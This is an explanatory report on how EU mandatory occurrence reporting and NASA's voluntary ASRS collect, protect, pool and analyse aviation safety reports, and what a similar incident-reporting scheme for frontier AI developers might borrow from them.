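# Aviation safety reporting databases in the EU and the US as models for pooling AI incident data

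## Why aviation collects reports of events that were not accidents

In aviation safety reporting, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and ground staff send reports of events in which a flight went wrong, or nearly did, to people who study them. Most of these events hurt nobody. Two large systems collect such reports. EU law obliges aviation staff and companies to report listed events, and the reports go into a shared EU database. In the United States, NASA has run a voluntary and confidential scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation.

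### From accident to near miss

The words for these events have legal meanings that differ from everyday use. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs investigations, an accident is an event between the time the first person boards an aircraft to fly and the time the last person leaves it, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft takes damage that would normally need a major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. A cabin attendant breaking an ankle in turbulence is therefore an accident, even if the aircraft is undamaged. The definition excludes some kinds of damage, such as a hole in the nose cone from a bird strike.

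An aviation serious incident ranks one level below an accident. It is an event in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen, such as a galley fire that the crew puts out. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board's *Definition of a serious incident* lists fires and smoke as typical cases, even where the crew could extinguish them, along with fuel shortages and engine failures.

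The European Union's law on reporting, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrected it. For example, loaders put the baggage in the wrong hold, and the captain discovers before take-off that the aircraft is out of balance. Accidents and aviation serious incidents are occurrences too. The earlier directive on reporting (European Union, 2003) excluded them, so comparisons between old and new counts of occurrences have to allow for the change.

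A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, two aircraft pass much closer than they should and one turns away, without the passengers noticing. Neither EU regulation defines the term. Swiss investigators list near misses between aircraft as serious incidents, but a milder one would be an ordinary occurrence, so near misses overlap with both categories.

The organisation that runs the activity and sends in the reports is the operator: an airline, an airport, an air traffic control provider. (EU law keeps that word for whoever flies the aircraft and calls the wider class "organisations".)

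### The precursor argument

The case for collecting reports of less serious events starts with how rare accidents have become. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, and eight of them were fatal. At those rates, an airline with 100,000 flights a year would have an accident every seven to eight years on average and a fatal one every 48 years or so, which is too seldom for its safety department to learn from accidents alone.

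Before occurrence reporting, European aviation became safer mainly by investigating crashes and fixing what had caused them. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), that method had reached its limits, above all because traffic kept growing. In 2014, forecasters expected traffic to almost double by 2030. The rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant for a decade, and if it remained constant, doubling the number of flights would double the number of fatal accidents.

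Reports of less serious events also help identify the causes of accidents. EU legislators justified the 2014 regulation by observing that lesser incidents and deficiencies often precede an accident and reveal the same hazards. The European Commission has said that accidents often result from a chain of events. If so, several things usually have to go wrong together to cause a crash. Far more often, only one or two do, and reports of those occurrences describe some of the links in the chain.

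On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, then searched the reporting systems for earlier warnings. Its safety-data group found an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport (Price, 2026, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). The people who filed them complained of complex airspace, trouble with radio communication, controllers working two positions at once, and helicopters flying above their recommended altitude.

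Each of these recurred on the night of the collision. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the board chair's testimony (Homendy, 2026), described one controller covering both the aeroplane and the helicopter position, with up to twelve aircraft on his frequency. The helicopter crew missed parts of two of his messages. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, on a helicopter route with a recommended maximum of 200 feet.

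### Where the argument weakens

Hindsight makes this kind of evidence look stronger than it is. Once a collision has happened, an investigator knows which reports to pull. The same systems hold reports of many other hazards that never led to an accident, and some of those may have looked just as alarming. EU legislators acknowledged in a recital of the 2014 regulation that analysts who look back after an accident find risks they might otherwise have missed. The recital also asks member states not to prosecute officials over reasonable judgements that hindsight proves wrong. The legislators' own statement is also qualified by the word "often", and some failures are the first of their kind and leave no earlier reports to find.

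The number of near misses depends on how a near miss is defined. Price's group compared several counts for the Washington airport. Aeroplanes and helicopters came within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month, and within 1,000 feet 65.6 times a month. A different system, which looked for pairs within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, gave 390 a month. The group, which had begun the work because the first estimates contradicted one another, found no standard definition of a close encounter.

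These figures also bear on a dispute about ratios. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 events with no injury. Many safety managers treated this as close to a law, which would mean that reducing the small events reduces the large ones in proportion. Critics, including the safety engineer Fred Manuele, have objected that nobody can now check the records behind the ratio, and that disasters often have causes that minor mishaps do not share.

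The Washington data do not support a fixed ratio between accidents and less serious events. According to Homendy, there were 348 encounters within 500 feet and 4,067 within 1,000 feet between January 2018 and February 2025, compared with one collision. FlightGlobal reported 15,214 "close-proximity events" for October 2021 to December 2024, of which 85 were serious, according to Gizmodo. An analyst could defend any of these four numbers as the base of the pyramid. The counts of more serious events do not always move together either. According to IATA, accidents worldwide fell from 54 in 2024 to 51 in 2025, while fatal accidents rose from seven to eight. ICAO, the UN's aviation body, wrote in *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* that deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78, largely because one accident killed 260 people. One year's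 change in such small numbers proves little, but it does show why less serious events are a better guide to the causes of accidents than to the number of deaths next year.

A low count can also mean nobody is reporting. Price found that the Army's safety database contained no mishaps, near misses or hazard reports from its helicopters near the airport. Yet radar data showed that 49% of helicopters on the route had exceeded the altitude limit at least once.

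Somebody also has to read the reports. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the NTSB faulted the FAA for insufficient analysis of data that already showed repeated close encounters. Gizmodo reported from the board's hearing that FAA staff had reviewed near-collisions case by case. The NTSB included the failure to review available data regularly in the official probable cause. The Washington collision is good evidence that precursors existed, but it doesn't show that collecting data on them is enough.

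### Why one operator cannot see the pattern

When an event is rare, a single operator can only review each occurrence on its own, however diligent its staff. Suppose a supplier changes the rubber seal in a valve that helps move the wing flaps, and the new seal stiffens in cold weather. Over the following year, ten airlines each have one flight on which the flaps come out slowly. The pilots notice, land a little faster on a long runway, and write a report. At each airline, a mechanic replaces the valve, the flaps work again, and the safety office closes the file.

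Each of the ten offices has acted reasonably. Suppose valves of this type stick about once in 100,000 flights from ordinary wear, and each airline makes 60,000 flights a year. Each airline would then expect 0.6 such events a year, so a single one is unremarkable. No airline thinks one worn valve is worth writing to the supplier about, so the supplier hears nothing.

Pooling the ten reports reveals the fault because all ten valves had the new seal. The total alone would not reveal it, since 600,000 flights should produce about six sticking valves and ten is within the range of bad luck. But if aircraft with the new seal made only 4,000 of those flights, ordinary wear would explain 0.04 events among them, or one in 25 years, rather than ten. An analyst could sort the reports by part because every report named it. Had half the airlines written only "flap problem, fixed", the pattern would have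 been much harder to find.

The EU's 2014 regulation divides the work along these lines. Operators manage the risks of their own activities, while national authorities and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) handle risks that affect a whole country or the Union. The regulation also adds analysis at Union level, because a small state may see only one sticking valve when there have been ten across the Union.

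### Three kinds of record

Operators, pools and investigators keep different records, and the Washington collision shows what each can contribute.

An operator's own records hold the most detail about its daily work, and its managers can act on them the same day, but they cover only one organisation and depend on its recording habits. The Army's database had no records on the relevant problem, and because the Army had no programme for monitoring flight data from its helicopters, its managers did not know how often crews flew too high.

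A pooled database collects reports from many operators so that analysts can search them together. Its records are usually less detailed than the operators' own files, and nobody investigates most of the events in it. Its main strength is that analysts can compare events across organisations. Around Washington, no single pool allowed this comparison for helicopters and aeroplanes. Price listed six separate reporting systems and four sources of position data, with different rules on who could see the data, and found that the organisations had limited awareness of it.

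An accident investigation examines one event in depth. In the EU, an independent national authority must investigate every accident and serious incident involving aircraft covered by EU safety law, with narrow exceptions for some drones and light aircraft, and may investigate less serious events if it expects to learn from them. Its investigators have a right of immediate access to the site, the wreckage and the flight recorders, and they can question witnesses and demand the operator's records. The law forbids them to apportion blame. Pilots cannot report a word they did not hear, so only an investigation like this could have shown that the helicopter crew never heard "circling", which described how the jet would manoeuvre to reach its runway, or that a 0.8-second press of a microphone button in the helicopter blocked the instruction to pass behind the jet.

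### The same idea for frontier AI

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and many others build products on those models. A fault in one model can therefore appear as a single odd event at each of many firms, much like the valve. Since 2018 several groups have tried to borrow aviation's approach, and laws in California and the EU now require developers to report certain events. The best-documented attempt is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor explicitly modelled on aviation. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents that it held in March 2025. They accepted the criticism that it falls short of its original aim, because volunteers and editors fill it from news stories, which seldom contain enough technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. Unlike aviation's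 databases, it cannot draw on specialist investigators. Since its editors began recording public responses from the companies involved, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one. Copying the database without the duties, protections and analysts around it did not reproduce what aviation has. It is still unclear which parts of the European and American systems, from the single report to the sector-wide trend, would work among the few companies that build frontier AI.

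## How the EU collects and pools mandatory reports

Directive 2003/42/EC required every EU member state to set up a mandatory reporting system, store the reports and share them with the other states. Two Commission regulations of 2007 added a central repository and rules on who could ask for its contents. A 2014 regulation replaced all three laws and has applied since 15 November 2015.

### Why the first attempt failed

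The directive gave states considerable freedom to decide what their pilots and controllers had to report. According to the European Commission's 2021 evaluation, the scope of reporting varied between countries, and the number of reports varied with it. If one country reported more runway events than another, an analyst could not tell whether its runways were more dangerous or its list of reportable events was longer. Some people did not report events because they feared the consequences, and the directive did not require anyone to run a voluntary reporting scheme.

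A more basic problem was that the central repository held too little information to be useful. The rules required states to de-identify the data so heavily that national authorities and EASA could not see crucial parts of the reports. An authority has to know which airport or airline was involved before it can ask anyone to fix a problem. Even with this protection, some states withheld reports because they feared that others would use them to compare safety records for commercial or marketing purposes.

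The directive also contained no rules on analysis. States had to collect reports, but no provision specified what anyone should do with them afterwards.

### Who has to report, and what

Suppose that at eight o'clock on Monday 1 June 2026, an Irish airline's jet is about to land in Portugal when a van drives onto the runway. The controller tells the pilots to climb away, and nobody is hurt. This is a runway incursion, in which a vehicle, aircraft or person is on a runway where it should not be.

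Under Article 4(6) of the European Union's 2014 regulation, the duty to report starts with individuals. It applies to the captain, or the next crew member in the chain of command if the captain cannot report, as well as to air traffic controllers and anyone whose job is connected with the airport's safety management. The article also covers people who design, build or maintain aircraft, people who sign aircraft off as fit to fly, technicians who look after navigation equipment, and ground handlers who fuel, load, de-ice or tow aircraft. A fuelling company's driver is probably covered. Someone who cuts the airport's grass probably isn't, but can report voluntarily under Article 5, which requires every organisation and every state to run a voluntary system for people and events outside the mandatory one.

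The duty to report falls on individuals, so an airline cannot avoid a report by deciding that an event was minor. Article 4(2) also requires each organisation to set up a mandatory reporting system for its staff. Article 21 leaves the penalties for breaking the regulation to the member states.

Article 4(1) covers occurrences that may represent a significant risk to aviation safety and that involve flying, the technical condition of aircraft, air navigation services, or airports and their ground services. Article 4(5) leaves the detailed list to the European Commission, whose *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) has a separate annex for each of these four areas and a simplified one for gliders, balloons and small aircraft. "Actual or potential taxiway or runway incursion" appears in the annexes for flying, air navigation and airports, so a single incursion can produce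 three reports, from the captain, the controller and the airport's safety staff. Unless an authority merges them, the pool will hold more reports than events.

Many entries on the list, such as a rejected take-off, a hard landing or use of the crew's oxygen supply, require no judgement. Others apply only if the event "has or could have endangered" the aircraft or a person, so the reporter has to estimate the risk. In its 2021 evaluation, the Commission gave this difficulty as one reason why nobody could tell whether all relevant events were reaching the repository.

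The Commission can change the list without reopening the regulation, and it did so in 2026. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1821 adds entries for drones and information security and removes certain aviation security events (EASA, 2026). The trade site FOD News (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the text on 27 July 2026 and that drones now have their own annex. The new information security entry covers abnormal system behaviour caused by an information security incident, such as malware or corrupted data (Papageorgiou, 2026).

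The drone rules came six years after the Commission noticed the gap they fill. Their recitals, reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, trace them to the Commission's 2020 evaluation. Frontier AI would also need a list that officials can amend without new legislation, but six years would be far too long to close a gap in it, since ChatGPT did not exist six years ago.

### From the runway to the repository

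Under Article 4(7), the captain has 72 hours from becoming aware of the event to report it, so until eight o'clock on Thursday 4 June. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a later report. If he uses all of that time and the airline hears of the event only from him, Article 4(8) gives the airline another 72 hours, until Sunday morning, to notify the authority of the country where it is established. The airline has to report as soon as possible within that time.

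Airlines and air traffic control providers told the European Commission that the 72-hour reporting deadline was too tight. The Commission replied that the regulation allows later reports in exceptional circumstances. That exception is in Article 4(7), which covers individuals such as captains, but Article 4(8), which covers organisations such as airlines, has no equivalent.

The airline reports this event to the Irish authority, while the Portuguese air traffic control provider and the airport report it to the Portuguese one. Under Article 6(3), each state can choose its civil aviation authority, its accident investigation authority or another independent body to receive reports. Organisations certified or approved by EASA, such as many aircraft designers, report to EASA instead under Article 4(9).

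If the van and the jet came close enough for the event to count as a serious incident, someone must also notify the accident investigators, under a separate 2010 regulation. Investigators told the Commission they were worried that organisations might confuse the two duties and notify only the authority that collects occurrence reports.

Each organisation designates staff to handle reports independently and protect the identity of the people involved (Article 6(1)). The organisation stores each report in its own database and gives it a provisional risk score, which the authority reviews. The authority then enters the report in the national database (Article 6(6)). Under Article 16(3), it may not record any personal details there, although the Commission found that staff occasionally did so by mistake. If a required detail is missing, the authority may enter "unknown" but should try to complete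 the report later.

Article 9(1) then gives the authority 30 days from entering the report in the national database to transfer it to the European Central Repository (ECR). The regulation sets no deadline for the entry itself, so the time a report waits to be entered does not count toward the 30 days. If an authority notices something that another state should know about, Article 9(3) requires it to forward the information as soon as possible, without relying on the repository.

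### The analysis that follows

The first report can be brief because the analysis comes later. Article 13(1) requires each organisation to analyse its occurrences and identify the hazards behind them. If it finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send its authority any preliminary results and the action it plans within 30 days of the reporter's notification (Article 13(4)). The captain reported on 4 June, so these are due by 4 July. The final results are due "in principle" within three months, by 4 September.

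The airport has the same obligations, and in this case its analysis would probably matter more than the airline's. If its safety staff find that a bush hid the stop sign from the driver, the airport has to remove the bush in good time and check afterwards that vans stop (Article 13(2)). It also has to tell its staff regularly what it has done about such events (Article 13(3)). The Portuguese authority monitors the action and, if it thinks the airport has done too little, must ensure that the airport does more (Article 13(8)). Results that the authority stores in its national database should reach the ECR within two months (Article 13(9)).

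The duty to send results has a gap because it applies only if the organisation itself concludes that there is a risk. The authority can ask for any analysis it has not received, but someone there first has to notice that it is missing.

Many companies told the European Commission that 30 days was too short for a preliminary analysis, and most also found the three-month deadline too tight, although it applies only "in principle", which allows for justified delays. A scheme for a handful of frontier developers could copy the practice of notifying quickly and explaining later unchanged, because it does not depend on how many organisations take part. It is less certain that three months would be enough to explain why an AI model misbehaved.

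### Who may see what

The 2014 regulation corrected the directive's main mistake by distinguishing two levels of removing identifying details. Under Article 2, disidentified information contains no personal data such as names and addresses. Anonymised information also omits the organisation's name and any other detail that could reveal who was involved.

Article 10(1) of Regulation 376/2014 gives every aviation safety regulator and accident investigation authority in the Union full online access to the occurrence information in the European Central Repository (ECR). The reports are disidentified but have fields for the operator, the aircraft's registration and its call sign. For example, the Portuguese authority can see that a jet belonged to an Irish airline, but not who was flying it.

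Everyone else must request information from the repository, and only the "interested parties" listed in Annex II may do so. They include manufacturers, maintenance companies, airlines, airports, training organisations, researchers and foreign authorities, as well as individual pilots, controllers and engineers and their professional bodies. For security reasons, they may not search the repository directly (Article 10(4)). Journalists and passengers are not on the list, and Article 20 gives these restrictions priority over the EU's general law on public access to documents. The public gets aggregated figures in a safety review that each state must publish at least once a year.

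An airline that wants data from the ECR fills in a form stating what information it needs, why, and how it will use it. It sends the form to the point of contact in its own country; applicants from outside the Union write to the Commission. The point of contact judges each request and releases no more than the purpose requires. The airline can get detailed information about its own flights. It gets only aggregated or anonymised data on matters unrelated to its own equipment, operations or field, unless it gives a detailed written justification for more. Companies and research bodies, but not individual pilots, can also arrange a regular supply of anonymised data about their own field.

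Recipients may not use the data for commercial purposes or to assign blame, and they need written consent to pass it on. Those who break these rules can lose future access and may face penalties. Points of contact record every request, and according to EASA (2025), these requests are now kept in a restricted area of the website that authorities use to access the reporting software. By 2021 the Commission had found no indication that anyone was using ECR data for purposes other than safety, and it counted this among the regulation's greatest successes. Leaving out company names works in aviation because there are many airlines and airports. In a field with only five companies, competitors could often guess which one a report concerned.

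### New software and an uncertain total

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, developed ECCAIRS, the software for storing and exchanging these reports, and also ran the repository. National authorities complained that the program was slow and hard to use. After a study in 2017, the Commission decided to replace it and to hand its management to EASA from 2020. ECCAIRS 2 went live in October 2020 and runs in a web browser. The Commission expected it to combine the national databases into a single European view without copying them.

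EASA's *European Coordination Centre for Accident and Incident Reporting Systems (ECCAIRS) 2* still describes member states as collecting data nationally and transmitting it to the European Central Repository (ECR). EASA manages the software on behalf of the Commission. The Commission manages the repository under Article 8(1) of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, although EASA's user guide calls the ECR a database that EASA manages.

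The software is also used outside Europe. ICAO runs its own version, and states with few IT resources can usually report accidents and incidents through it for free. A state that wants a full national database pays EASA an annual fee to cover its costs, and a state with its own system can connect it to ECCAIRS 2. According to Uniting Aviation's *ECCAIRS 2*, the platform uses ICAO's standard categories for events, and ICAO is phasing out the older version.

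The repository grew quickly under the 2014 regulation. According to the European Commission, it held 1,125,264 reports at the end of 2014 and 2,548,578 at the end of 2019. By then, its reports came from EASA, the 28 EU member states, Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. They sent 291,458 reports in 2019, up from just over 200,000 in 2015.

The total grew by more than the annual figures would suggest. It rose by about 1.42 million in five years, or roughly 285,000 a year, nearly the 2019 figure. If the annual number had climbed steadily from 200,000, the increase would have been closer to 1.2 million. Either some of the years in between were busier than 2019, or states also uploaded older reports. The Commission took the 2019 annual figure and the totals from separate extracts, which may explain part of the difference.

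More reports do not necessarily mean more danger. The Commission's consultants used data from 2009 to 2015 to forecast how many reports there would have been without the regulation, allowing for traffic growth. The actual numbers were higher, which is consistent with people reporting a larger share of events. But the forecast can't rule out other causes, and the regulation also widened the range of events that people had to report.

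A current total is harder to establish. The home page of the ECCAIRS portal lists 2.3 million occurrence reports and 65 authorities. The figure is undated and, without explanation, lower than the total for 2019. EASA may have removed duplicates when it moved the data, British reports may have been removed after the United Kingdom left the EU, or the portal may count something different from the ECR. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) does not provide a comparable total, because its occurrence data come from ICAO, Eurocontrol and industry as well as member states. Both totals exceed two million reports.

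### Where the flow breaks down

Some states uploaded reports that concerned another country without telling it. In the runway example, the Irish authority could enter the captain's account in the ECR, meet its 30-day deadline and never alert its Portuguese colleagues. They could access the report but would have to find it among more than two million others. The European Commission found that the countries concerned were sometimes unaware of such reports and so could not use them. Article 9(3) already requires authorities to forward important information, so the problem lay more in how authorities applied the rules than in the rules themselves. In 2021 the Commission expected ECCAIRS 2 to help, but the software had been running for only a few months and there was little evidence yet that it did.

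Mandatory and voluntary reports both go into one national database and from there into the ECR, according to *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting*, an EASA presentation (Poralla, 2026). Article 5(8) allows this, and many authorities prefer it because they want organisations to send them everything. Mixing the two kinds makes voluntary reports hard to count, so nobody can tell whether the voluntary systems are working. The Commission wrote that most member states do not separate them, but in the workshop for national authorities that it cites as evidence, only 14 of 39 participants said this about their own country.

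In a survey of 71 people from authorities, companies and staff associations, 45 thought the system collected all occurrences that endangered safety, and 41 thought the reports gave a complete and clear picture of the risks. Authorities were more satisfied than companies, whose representatives said some events still went unreported. The companies are closer to the events, so their doubts deserve some weight, but neither side could measure what was missing. Some organisations had no voluntary reporting system, and others had no formal process for checking the quality of their reports.

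National authorities criticised the regulation for not defining "analysis", although it sets out in detail how to report, collect and store occurrences. They spent so much time processing reports that they had little left to study them, and the depth of analysis varied from state to state. It is also unclear who should enforce the rules. The regulation gives the designated authority no explicit mandate to oversee compliance, and where a state has designated its accident investigators, they often lack the powers of an ordinary aviation regulator.

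The companies that supply the reports often do not know what happens to them. At a workshop in November 2019, 23 of 25 industry participants said it was not very clear, or not clear at all, what happened to a report after it reached the authority. They were also disappointed by the lack of feedback. Article 13(3) requires employers to inform their own staff, but no article requires an authority to tell an airline what it did with the airline's report. The Commission concluded that the lack of feedback and the work of filling in the required fields reduced people's motivation to report to some extent.

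## How NASA collects and processes voluntary reports

Reporting to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary, whereas European captains must by law report listed events even if they never hear back. NASA therefore has to keep pilots, controllers and mechanics willing to report, and much of the system's design serves that purpose.

### The warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727 from Indianapolis, was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport near Washington. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately. That altitude applied only to a later part of the route. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 85 passengers and seven crew.

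Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance on the same approach, narrowly missed the mountain and landed. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a history from about 2002, the pilots reported the incident to their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its pilots but had no way of sharing the warning with other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives the same account.

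Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until early 2018, recalled that United had also told the FAA, which did not know what to do with the information. She said this in an interview for *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from AOPA, the US association of private pilots and aircraft owners. NASA's written histories do not mention United telling the FAA. If she is right, the missing pieces were a channel for sending such a warning and someone whose job was to read it and pass it on.

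### Why the reports go to NASA

The FAA first tried to collect the reports itself. In May 1975 it opened the Aviation Safety Reporting Program and offered not to discipline people who reported promptly, with exceptions such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence. Reynard, a former ASRS director, wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon showed misgivings about giving such sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does research and cannot punish anyone, to redesign the programme and take over the reports.

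According to Connell's blunter account, the FAA's programme had received no reports after six months, and the Air Line Pilots Association had told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive them. The FAA seems to have made the change before the six months were up, since its *Advisory Circular 00-46D* dates its agreement with NASA to 15 August 1975. The two accounts agree on the reason for the change.

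ASRS opened on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*). The FAA had offered a waiver of discipline under both ASRS and its own earlier programme, so having NASA receive the reports instead of the FAA probably explains much of the difference in reporting. However, NASA also redesigned the scheme, promised confidentiality and involved pilots' and controllers' representatives from the start, which makes the effect of changing the recipient hard to isolate.

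The agreement bars the FAA from seeking the identity of anyone who files a report or appears in one, and bars NASA from releasing it. The FAA also limits the penalties it imposes on people who report. NASA regards those penalties as a matter between the FAA and the aviation community. The frontier AI industry could copy this division of roles regardless of how many developers it has, if a technically competent body without enforcement powers agreed to receive the reports.

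### Who files, and how

Suppose the van from the Portuguese example had driven onto a runway in Ohio, in front of an American airline's jet, on Monday 1 June 2026. The law would not require the jet's first officer to tell NASA, but she could fill in a form on the ASRS website, which takes about half an hour, or post a paper one. NASA has separate forms for controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators, and anyone else with a safety concern can use the general one.

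Reporters may have more than one reason to write. Writing in the mid-1990s, Reynard found that people admitted to human error in more than 70% of reports. But according to AOPA, about 42% of reports in 2018 did not involve breaking a rule, so many reporters were not seeking protection from a penalty.

Today an airline employee would more probably report to her employer than directly to NASA. Many US airlines run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which staff report to a partnership between the company, the FAA and usually a union. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* lists 767 such programmes at 262 operators. Airlines can forward these reports to NASA electronically, so staff do not have to report twice.

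Airlines now forward most ASRS reports to NASA. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, a filing that federal law requires of agencies that collect information, NASA estimated that it could receive up to 126,000 reports a year. Airlines would forward 107,100 of them (85%), and another 18,660 would come through the website and 240 on paper.

The airline has therefore seen most of these reports before NASA does. According to NASA's own history, staff may be less than frank about their mistakes in company programmes, and a company may be tempted to hold back information that makes it look bad. NASA does not filter what it receives, but it cannot recover details that a pilot left out for fear of her manager.

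### From first reading to public record

NASA stamps each report with the date and time of receipt. Two analysts then read it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* (data to December 2023). The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, though AOPA found that student pilots from San Jose State University also helped with the first reading.

The analysts assign the report to broad categories and decide how much further work it needs. If the captain and the controller have also reported the van, the analysts combine the accounts into one record. The European repository could hold three records of the same event.

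The system does not cover accidents or crimes. In Reynard's time, a lawyer read every report first. The lawyer sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the reporters' names attached. NASA told the reporters that it had done so.

During this first reading, the analysts also look for urgent hazards. If the first officer writes that a bush hides the stop sign from drivers, the analysts can warn the airport at once without naming the reporter.

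An analyst who wants to know more can telephone her, but only while NASA still knows who she is. Analysts may make no other outside enquiries, so they cannot ask the controller, the driver or the airport whether her account is right. Reynard explained that the system's mandate forbids such checks and that NASA lacks the resources to investigate. The record therefore remains the reporter's version, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns users that nobody has verified the reports.

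That limit has an advantage, because people can more easily explain their actions after a near miss than after an accident. Reynard argued that accident investigators usually establish what happened but struggle to find out why people acted as they did, because the pilots may be dead and survivors fear lawsuits. After a near miss, the pilot is alive and seldom faces legal liability, so she can explain, for instance, that she assumed the van was on a parallel taxiway.

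NASA then de-identifies the report. The top of the form, the identification strip, carries the reporter's name and address. NASA returns the strip to the reporter with the date stamp, as proof that she reported, and deletes its own copy. Analysts also replace the names of people and companies and any aircraft numbers. Many records list the airport as "ZZZ", but busy airports often keep their names. When the record is complete, NASA destroys the original report. According to AOPA, ASRS had never exposed a reporter's identity in more than a million reports.

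Analysts then code the event, describing it in fixed categories so that others can search for it. NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) is 16 pages long. If a part was involved, the analyst names it and marks whether it failed, malfunctioned, was poorly designed or was used improperly. Reynard's analysts also coded what had prevented an accident, which in the Ohio case would be the controller's order to climb away. A second analyst checks the coding before the record enters the public database.

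### Most reports stop early

Only a small share of reports goes through all of these steps. The latest figure, from AOPA in 2018, is that the online database holds about 7% of the reports received. If that share has not changed, NASA would publish fewer than 9,000 of the 126,000 reports it receives each year. For the rest, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, NASA keeps the broad categories from the first reading but not the reporter's narrative.

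An older article by InvestigateWest, a news organisation, put the share of reports that staff fully processed at 20%. The drop since then is consistent with the system receiving more reports without more money, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

The analysts select reports by judging their safety content. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a presentation by the system's director (Hooey, 2021), describes this as triage. The approach makes sensible use of scarce experts, but it means that the public database cannot show how often something happens. Reynard also recognised a risk, because his staff often thought a report trivial until later ones showed that it pointed to an underlying problem. If an analyst sets aside a report of a slow wing flap in June and nine more arrive by December, only the first report's categories remain, without its narrative.

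### What NASA does with the reports

Alert messages are NASA's most direct tool. NASA sends urgent information in Alert Bulletins and less urgent information in For Your Information notices, and staff discuss some of both in a monthly call with the FAA and others. In 2023, one notice concerned taxiway markings at Los Angeles. The airport replied that the area met the standards but that pilots might struggle to see its painted X in bad weather. It promised to enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway edge so that no one would think the pavement was in use.

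Alerts can also reach organisations outside aviation. Pilots flying over the California desert complained that mirrors at a solar power plant were blinding them. NASA issued an alert, and the reports also reached the state's energy commission. The plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors, and complaints became rarer. The FAA had reviewed and approved the plant without preventing the problem.

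Government bodies can ask NASA for a rapid analysis, called a quick response, which it usually delivers within two to ten working days. One examined misconduct by airline passengers. NASA had produced 145 by the end of 2023, or about three a year. It also searches the database for outsiders, such as the NTSB, which requested a search on aircraft movements on the ground at New York's Kennedy Airport. These requests have become less common, presumably because anyone has been able to search the database online since 2006. About 230 of the more than 7,600 requests came in the ten years to 2023.

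CALLBACK, a monthly bulletin first published in July 1979, brings lessons from the reports to people who do not search the database. According to the aviation magazine Flying, the bulletin's name comes from the analysts' telephone calls. Each issue contains extracts from reports on a theme, such as icing or a pilot's walk-around inspection before a flight, so that readers can learn from other people's mistakes. NASA says that people read it more than 1.5 million times a year.

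In Reynard's time, every reporter also received the latest issue of the newsletter with the returned strip, along with a letter of thanks, blank forms and sometimes a personal note from the analyst. He thought most people would stop writing if they saw no result. Returned strips and a newsletter would be a cheap way to provide the feedback that European companies were disappointed not to get.

Focused studies take longer and usually begin with a question from the FAA. Since 2007 ASRS staff have studied encounters with wake vortices, the swirling air behind an aircraft, which can roll a smaller aircraft. They record the distance between the two aircraft, their types, the runway layout and how severe the pilot thought the encounter was. They report to the FAA every quarter. A similar study of hazardous cargo began in 2018.

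### Volume, and what recipients do with alerts

By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, but it received 8,846 in February 2026. Pilots sent 69% of those, flight attendants 15%, and controllers and mechanics about 3% each. Staff issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airports.

| Period | Reports | Alerts | Reports per alert |
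|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 1,464 | 130 | 11 |
| 2014 to 2023 | 928,282 | 1,556 | 597 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 | 36 | 246 |

Alerts have become far rarer relative to reports since 1976, but analysts are not necessarily missing more hazards. A new system finds hazards that nobody has pointed out before, and several pilots may now report the same broken light, which needs only one alert. The counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations from a shortage of staff time. The recent rise in alerts is hard to interpret from one month, but NASA issued about 700 alerts between the end of 2023 and April 2026, a monthly rate roughly twice the average of the previous decade.

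Much less is known about what happens after an alert goes out. Fifty years ago, Billings and colleagues counted replies to 108 of the 130 alerts from the first quarter. Recipients were taking action on 70, more than half of the 130, at a time when the scheme was new and had the FAA's attention.

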